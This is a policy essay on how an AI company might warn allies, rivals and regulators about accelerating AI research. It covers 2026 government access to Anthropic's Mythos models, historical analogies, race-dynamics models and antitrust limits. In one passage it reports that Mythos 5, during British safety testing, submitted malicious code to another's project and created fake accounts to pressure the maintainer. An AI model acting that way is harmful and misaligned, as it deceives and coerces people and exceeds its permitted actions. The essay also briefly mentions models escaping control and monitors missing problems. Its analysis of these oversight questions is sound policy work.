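Allies would face most of the same dangers as the country where the acceleration began, but would have less power over the company responsible. A model that escaped its developer's control in San Francisco could attack a bank in Frankfurt as easily as one in New York.

Some allies can also check the evidence, which is valuable when estimates of the speed-up vary as widely as METR's did. By April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the institute has more overall capacity than CAISSI.

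Unlike CAISI's staff, the British institute's testers don't answer to the US president, who can't dismiss them or tell them to stop publishing. In July, during the institute's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to someone else's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute published an incident report and then an analysis of the model's behaviour, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). An American company that wants a check outside the executive branch could turn to the institute, provided the institute can still get the evidence.

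Any plan to slow AI development would also need allies' cooperation. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. The US government and OpenAI are backing data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Barnett's limit on training would require several of these countries to track chips or admit inspectors, and negotiating the terms would take time.

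### Reasons to make them wait

Each allied government told of a warning has ministers, officials and advisers who could leak it. Suppose two agencies in each of six countries are told, and each has the 1% monthly chance of leaking assumed earlier. The chance that none of the 12 leaks is about 89% over one month (0.99^12) but only 55% over five months (0.99^60). The risk of a leak is therefore a much stronger reason to keep the embargo short than to leave allies out of it.

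Warning allies early can also lead to bargaining. An ally may ask for something in return for its help, such as access to the company's best model, and the home government can bargain too. After the British institute missed out on one Anthropic model in September, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it weren't "the global leader in censorship". Byrne doesn't speak for the US government, but his remark shows how easily people can tie a safety test to an unrelated dispute.

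Some allies also have AI companies. A French minister who learned that an American company had tripled its research speed might give the French developer Mistral more money and loosen the rules it faces. But Mistral couldn't work out how to copy the speed-up from a summary figure, and the minister would learn the same thing later from the newspapers.

### Knowing about a danger without having the model

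An allied government can be told about a model without being able to test it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it was already discussing the model with Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The agency's head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given it meaningful insight into how the model worked, but the BSI couldn't test it. The agency could therefore tell German companies to patch their systems faster, but it had to rely on Anthropic's account of the model's capabilities.

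Even full access to a model would leave much of an acceleration warning unchecked, because tests of a model don't show how much faster the company now works. An ally that wants to check a warning should therefore ask for a confidential look at the company's internal records, like the one METR had, before it asks for access to the model.

Giving allies access to a model also creates risks that telling them AI research has doubled in speed does not. More people could misuse or steal the model, and testing can go wrong, as the British institute found in July. A government may also reasonably want to patch its own banks before foreigners use a powerful hacking tool.

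### Who could test Mythos in 2026

The history of Anthropic's Mythos models is mostly about access, but it also shows how the US government treats allies when it thinks a model is dangerous. Anthropic briefed the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The National Security Agency got access to the model itself.

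Britain's AI Security Institute published its own test results within a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Most of the EU had little information about Mythos. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The EU's AI Office had regular contact with the company but wouldn't say whether they had discussed Mythos. According to The Decoder, the main reason was that Europe had no technical body comparable to the British institute. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but slow hiring and rigid pay made it hard to recruit specialists.

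Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, explained that the Act's binding duties didn't apply because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the European market. An acceleration could go unreported for the same reason, since a company may use the model that speeds up its research only internally. However, EU guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU or affects people's rights there. It's debatable whether a model that helps build the next Claude meets that test.

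Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign users be barred from Mythos 5, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, soon learned it wouldn't get access. Some American companies, including Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The order didn't seem to settle which existing users could keep the preview, so Anthropic apparently decided case by case, without publishing its criteria.

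Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a shared crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, because governments would have weaker evidence and less trust when they needed both. The argument is stronger for testing institutes than for ordinary foreign customers, who produce little evidence officials could use.

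After Commerce lifted the order, the government kept a role in choosing users. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

### The British institute loses its place

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the British institute, the Financial Times reported. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was apparently the first major model to reach users without the institute testing it, although comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

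Nobody has established whether Anthropic made this decision freely. The company gave no public reason. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

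Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Both companies declined to comment. The request covered the models they launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

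The official's account is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with that model. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so companies could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump and the two companies didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

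| When | What happened to allies | Who decided | Reason or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Britain tested Mythos Preview; EU bodies had little or no access | Anthropic | The model was too dangerous for wide access |
| June | Foreign users lost Mythos 5, and ENISA lost its promised access | US government | An unspecified security concern |
| September 1 | Britain didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release | Anthropic, perhaps at the government's request | Anthropic gave no public reason |
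| September 10 | The EU confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic, perhaps with US approval | The EU credited "constructive engagement" |
| Late September | The White House's request to delay British testing became public | US government | American systems had to be secure first |
| October | The White House reportedly withdrew the request | US government | No immediate comment |

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had already released that model's successor. The agency waited 156 days after the April announcement to test any Mythos model, about as long as the five-month embargo in the earlier example. OpenAI had already given it access to GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's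 cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the September episode "just the start". He said that no serious British strategy could rely on Britain's AI testing institute for more than two years, because the US government increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory, since an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The October reversal is some evidence against McBride's prediction, but it supports Newton-Rex's argument, because British access still depended on what American companies and officials would allow.

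None of this reporting suggests that officials told Anthropic or OpenAI to keep a danger secret from Britain. But officials who want to see a model before others do would probably want the same for evidence that AI research had tripled in speed. If a company told only the White House, the White House might ask it to delay telling Britain, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill would struggle to refuse.

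The company can reduce this problem by settling the order of warnings before it has anything to report. It could tell both governments that any acceleration warning will go to CAISSI and the British institute on the same day. American officials might object, but to a published rule rather than to what looked like disloyalty during an emergency. The first message should contain summary figures and a risk judgement. Detailed technical data may need an export licence, which the company's lawyers can deal with while British officials ask their first questions.

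### What happened when America stopped sharing atomic secrets

Britain has lost access to an American project before. In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade American officials to take the idea seriously. As the American project grew much larger, its leaders saw less to gain from sharing information with Britain. They also suspected that Britain wanted the information for its postwar nuclear industry, and in January 1943 they stopped sharing most of it.

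President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefit it could have after the war. A joint committee in Washington managed the work, and British scientists went to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. In September 1944 the two leaders added that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it.

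Congress didn't know about any of this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, severely restricted sharing atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that the law would have been different if Congress had seen the agreement. Fear of spies had also hardened opinion. In early 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May was convicted of passing on atomic secrets.

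Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Britain and the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation only in 1958. An ally that loses access to American AI might likewise spend more on its own programme, which would add a competitor that the United States has less influence over.

The case also supports some caution. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Americans at Los Alamos also spied for the Soviets, so excluding the British wouldn't have kept the design secret. But the damage Fuchs did came from sharing technical details, which an ally doesn't need on the first day of an acceleration warning.

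Secrecy towards Congress was probably the worst mistake for a modern agreement on warnings to repeat. A president can promise an ally early notice, but a later Congress can forbid it, and is more likely to if legislators never knew about the promise. An arrangement that Congress has debated, or at least read, has a better chance of surviving a spy scandal or a change of president.

### The warnings about Ukraine

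In October 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. President Biden raised the threat with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a summit in Rome at the end of the month, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in November. Britain largely agreed. French and German officials saw the same build-up of troops but thought Vladimir Putin was more likely bluffing. They also remembered 2003, when the United States had gone to war over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

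Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, American officials shared more intelligence than usual with allies, but they couldn't reveal every source. Some allies therefore had to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

The United States also took the warning to the public. On December 3, 2021, about five weeks after the Rome summit, *The Washington Post* reported an American assessment that Russia could attack with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. In January the British government accused Russia of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. In February American officials alleged that Russia planned to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war.

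The warnings did not stop Putin from invading Ukraine, but they made his pretexts less believable, and the private briefings gave allies time to prepare sanctions, which they agreed on within days of the invasion. Early notice helped even governments that doubted the warning, because they could draft a response before deciding whether they would need it.

Ukraine's government was among the doubters. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. An allied government with a large technology sector might complain similarly about a warning that AI progress is accelerating. Whoever holds the warning should listen to advice on wording and timing, but shouldn't let any ally veto telling others.

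A warning about AI acceleration would be harder to believe than the American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. Journalists could check part of that warning against commercial satellite photos of Russian tanks, and the invasion eventually confirmed it. Satellite photos couldn't show a doubling of research speed, and experts might still disagree a year later about whether it had happened. That makes it more important to let a few allied specialists examine the company's records early. If only American officials have seen them, allied ministers have good reason to be sceptical, because American intelligence about Iraq's weapons was wrong.

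### What EU officials may pass on

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. A company's warning to Brussels may therefore not reach every friendly regulator.

Article 78(5) makes an exception for foreign regulators. The Commission and the EU's member countries may exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if:

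- the exchange is necessary
- it follows the relevant international and trade agreements
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The rule permits sharing but doesn't require it. The arrangement also has to be in place first, and negotiating one after a warning arrives could easily take months. The word "regulatory" is another problem, because Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI test models but don't regulate companies. A cautious lawyer in Brussels might doubt that either qualifies.

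Under Article 78(4), the main confidentiality duties don't affect officials' rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. Officials could use this to defend telling the British government that a credible warning exists, though it would be a weaker basis for sending a company's training curves. A company that wants several governments to discuss its evidence with each other should give written consent when it sends the evidence, and name the agencies that may see it. Consent can't replace every legal condition, but it removes the most obvious objection to sharing.

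### Should a rival such as China hear too?

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project before the bomb was ready, without explaining how to make one. He had concluded that the Soviet Union would sooner or later build a bomb too. He thought an early approach might create enough trust for an agreement on international control, whereas a surprise would look like a threat.

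In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project before the bomb was ready. Churchill met him in May and was hostile. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders rejected the idea in writing and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking to the Russians. On July 24, 1945, less than two weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years, showed little interest.

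Western leaders gained very little by not telling Stalin about the bomb, because he already had details that Bohr never proposed to share. But telling him earlier might not have achieved much either, since he distrusted his allies and would probably have wanted a bomb whatever they said. Bohr's argument is stronger as a case against relying on secrecy than as a prediction that openness would have prevented the arms race.

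China already knows a good deal about the acceleration of American AI, since Chinese outlets covered Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude does. But Beijing has no reliable way to tell whether a sudden jump is real or what Washington intends to do about it, so Chinese leaders may assume the worst.

Governments have agreed to warn rivals about shared dangers before. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. Neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. A similar agreement for AI could cover a model that escapes control or starts improving itself without human approval, since each country would want the other to take precautions.

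Scientists from China and the West have proposed parts of such a system. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, a similar group asked governments to agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, meaning signs of danger that would trigger a response. Chatham House also lists information-sharing and emergency backchannels among the minimum requirements for global AI governance.

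Two governments could agree in advance on a few indicators of acceleration, such as the share of research that AI does without human direction or the time a company needs to match a year of earlier progress. Each would tell the other when one of its companies passed an agreed level. But the country that is ahead may hide its lead, or the one behind may exaggerate its progress to frighten the other into slowing down. Inspectors could help, but neither country is likely to let the other's officials read its companies' internal records.

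Even an unverified message has some value if it commits a government to something others can see, such as pausing a training run. A government that only announces it is ahead is more likely to start a race. The developer's government should therefore send the notice, because a company can't promise restraint on a country's behalf. The best time is probably after the company has secured its model weights and shortly before the public announcement. A few hours or days would be enough for leaders to explain their intentions privately, and would give Beijing very little time to exploit the news before it became public.

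## Does warning other developers slow a race or speed it up?

Whether a warning slows or speeds up a race depends mainly on what it reveals. News that one company is slightly ahead gives both the leader and its rivals a reason to cut corners. If the warning is about a danger that threatens every company, they all have a reason to be more careful, though companies unwilling to lose may carry on anyway. A company that wants its competitors to slow down with it also has to deal with competition law, which may prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back.

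### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these parts:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
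- Safety (s) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works without a disaster if the team wins.
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- Enmity (e), also from 0 to 1, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
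- When µ is large, skill usually decides the race. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays back as long as

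s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the laggard overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap Δ is larger than e.

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.05. Winning that way would be worth 0.05 to the laggard, the same as losing ((1 − 0.8) × 0.25), so it has nothing to gain. If the gap were 0.6, the leader could keep its safety at 0.75, and the chance of disaster would be 25%.

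### How knowledge changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one where teams know only their own capability and one where they don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the safety level for two teams and the average risk of disaster under three sets of assumptions, both calculated from their formulas.

| What teams know | Safety level with two teams (at most 1) | Risk: two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk: five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk: two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
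|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(2e) | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Their own capability | c/(1 + e) | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 42% | 67% | 67% |

When two teams are very hostile to each other, each extra piece of knowledge makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. Once the teams can see each other's capability, two strong teams will also take big risks if they are closely matched.

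Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but they note an exception, shown in the last column. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only your own. The five-team column is a reason not to worry too much about the difference, since Khan counted roughly five companies at the frontier. With five teams this hostile, learning the others' capabilities adds less than a percentage point to the risk.

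The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, only the winner's precautions matter, and all teams dislike each other equally. In the model, capabilities are fixed, whereas an acceleration changes them month by month. The teams also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, shared discoveries and mergers would help. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder that trust, so the case for keeping rivals ignorant is weaker than the headline result implies.

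### What changes when luck matters

A later model drops the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same set-up for two states but let the weaker one win sometimes. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the chance that the first state wins is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

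The number m is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably the better score wins. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

In both models, teams that know nothing are never in more danger than teams that know only their own capability. The models differ on whether learning a rival's capability as well makes teams safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their worked example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes riskier once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. Below that, it is safer even though the rivals are very hostile.

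In this model, openness makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they discover they are close. As luck matters more, cutting corners adds less to the chance of winning, so rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other change their behaviour more slowly. Even without luck, the extra danger from openness can be tiny. At the settings in that example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether or not rivals can see each other.

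Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. These are closer to the AI industry, where several companies train and release powerful models. In such races, the risk rises whatever the rivals know. A rival that is more careful slows only itself down, but everyone benefits, so each rival takes fewer precautions.

### Revealing that one developer is ahead

Both models calculate average risks before anyone knows the gap. A company with an acceleration warning may already have a fair idea of the gap, so it can ask what effect this particular news would have.

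In the same two-team case, with e = 1 and µ = 2, a leader that has a capability of 1.6 and knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If both teams then learn that the laggard is at 1.4, the gap is 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the laggard is instead at 0.4, the gap is 1.2 and the leader can take every precaution.

A company with a huge lead might slow the race by proving it, but one with a narrow lead should be careful about revealing it. Unfortunately, an early warning is most likely to come while the lead is narrow. If one company's research runs at three times the pace of a rival's, it gains the equivalent of two months' ordinary progress on that rival every month. A rival warned at the start can see that it is close but soon won't be, which gives it a strong reason to take risks immediately. Waiting for a wider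 gap would avoid this, but it would leave everyone else less time to prepare and one company with most of the power.

The warning can also make the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people think a race is more decisive when they expect rapid progress and are confident about how to achieve it. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States and Britain were spending heavily to move faster. News that automated AI research works could have a similar effect, even if it leaves out the methods. An honest estimate with a wide range, like METR's 1.1 to 2.9, should have a smaller effect.

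The historical evidence on revealing a lead is mixed. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States sped up a programme it had neglected and launched its own four months later. This fits the prediction for close rivals. The missile race of the same period fits less well. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans built faster instead of giving up, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four.

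Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the Soviets never backing up their boast, which left the Americans guessing. That may be right, but a government that fears its rival may also race hard from well behind. AI developers aren't superpowers, but a company told that it has lost its market may not give up either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. That finding offers little reassurance about a laggard that is both capable and very hostile.

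### Revealing a danger that everyone faces

Neither of the main models includes a warning about a shared danger, because the teams already know exactly how risky their choices are, but one is easy to add. In the earlier example, with enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chose a safety level of 0.25 and expected a 25% chance of success. Suppose both teams learn that the true chance is the square of the safety level, which is about 6% for the leader's choice.

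Overtaking is now worth (s − Δ)² to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − e)s². Cutting safety is now riskier for the laggard, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.36 without being overtaken. The true chance of success rises from 6% to 13%, but a disaster is still very likely.

The same warning works much better between teams that are less bothered by losing. With enmity of 0.4, it raises the chance of success from 25% to 79%. With enmity of 1, it changes nothing, because a team would gain no more from a rival's success than from a disaster. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a shared danger slows a race only if the teams could accept a rival winning.

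Leaders may be able to give laggards a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leading AI company could offer its safety tools, or access to a finished model, to rivals that stopped automating their own research. Both sides would have to gain more from the pact than from racing, which gets harder to arrange as the prize for winning grows.

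A single warning may reveal both a lead and a danger. If a company tells rivals, "Our research has tripled in speed and our monitors no longer catch everything," they learn that they are behind and that they should check their own monitors. The company can instead send competitors the safety finding and the tests that produced it, and report the size of the speed-up only to regulators. Competitors could then run the tests on their own systems without learning how far behind they were.

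### The Frontier Model Forum

A private channel for such messages already exists. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
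- Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate models, including who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and "model autonomy".

An acceleration warning fits the agreement's three categories only partly. A finding that a model can run a research project without people would probably count as model autonomy. But a tripling in the speed of a company's research describes the company, not one model's ability, and the Forum's examples don't mention research speed. Staffing figures, computing budgets and the share of work that AI leads are even further from the agreement's wording. The categories don't clearly forbid members to share such figures, but a company that wanted to keep them from its rivals could easily argue that the agreement doesn't cover them.

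The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary, so a member could withhold a warning without having to justify it. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information on security flaws and better safety procedures. This material helps the recipient defend itself and reveals little about the sender's research, so exchanging it is weak evidence that members would share news of an acceleration. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside the group, starting with other leading AI developers. Until then, a warning sent only through the Forum could miss a competitor that is just as close to automating its research.

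The channel is confidential, and the update has no information on how often companies used it. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, and noted that a developer may also choose to brief a government agency on a new capability. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a June hearing that trusted channels were needed to carry information from the industry to the public and policymakers. Members are not currently required to share any information with each other or with a government.

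### What competition law allows

The Forum says its arrangements ensure "antitrust compliance", but complying is easier when developers share information about jailbreaks than when they share a plan to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Criminal penalties reach $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only for blatant schemes such as price-fixing. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

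A company can slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law. It risks breaking the law if it agrees with rivals that none of them will release a better model before a certain date, because their customers then get worse products than they would have under competition.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

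Regulators have also acted against rivals who agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and settled the case the same year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete fully on cleaning diesel exhaust. A court might treat AI companies differently because they would be delaying something they considered dangerous, while the carmakers delayed something that made their products safer, but lawyers couldn't guarantee that outcome.

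Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend, since courts usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level until developers can monitor them is more like a safety standard than an agreement not to train new models before June. The defence is stronger the more closely the condition follows a specific danger and the more easily any company can meet it.

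Exchanging data is not automatically illegal either, but current figures on each company's plans could help rivals coordinate. For years the American antitrust agencies offered some protection to third-party surveys that combined data from at least five organisations, if the data were more than three months old. The agencies wrote this rule for health care and withdrew it in 2023. The rule would have been a poor fit for acceleration warnings anyway, because data that old would be of little use.

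Government encouragement doesn't make an agreement legal. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials who knew of a scheme and tacitly approved it could not give oil companies immunity. But there are lawful ways to involve the government:

- Companies can jointly ask Congress or an agency to impose a limit on all of them.
- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits.
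- Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government can use that as a defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would do.

All of these require officials to know why the companies want to slow down. A company hoping for a joint pause should therefore warn a regulator before it starts negotiating with competitors, or on the same day. It can still send rivals an urgent safety finding at once, because asking a competitor to check its monitors doesn't restrain trade.

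### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their curves

In late 2026 two rivals publicly shared evidence of acceleration. This followed a weekend in September when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since none wanted to slow down without assurance that the others wouldn't take advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to keep going.

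OpenAI's chief scientist moved first, publishing *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on November 22. It gave perplexity scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, and lower scores are better. Pachocki admitted that the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

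*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. METR soon found that the decline had sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Research didn't necessarily speed up sevenfold, because a model can improve in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured perplexity, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

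On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked all labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They backed perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

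Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4, publishing its curve "in kind" and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on perplexity, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Labs could also spend the wait developing better training methods to use once the limit was lifted.

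Outside analysts mostly agree with these objections but disagree about how much they matter. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download and found that at a fixed perplexity they still improved about half as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would be worthwhile, and would roughly cancel the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

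Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could cheat on such a limit. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, preferably along with restrictions on finding better training methods.

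The exchange is encouraging but very limited evidence about whether disclosure starts a race. Anthropic responded within 12 days by publishing its own data and offering to cooperate. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it also sped up its research, and both companies had already said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Competitors could also see from OpenAI's curve that improving the first stage of training was producing gains again after years of slow progress, which could help them decide where to invest.

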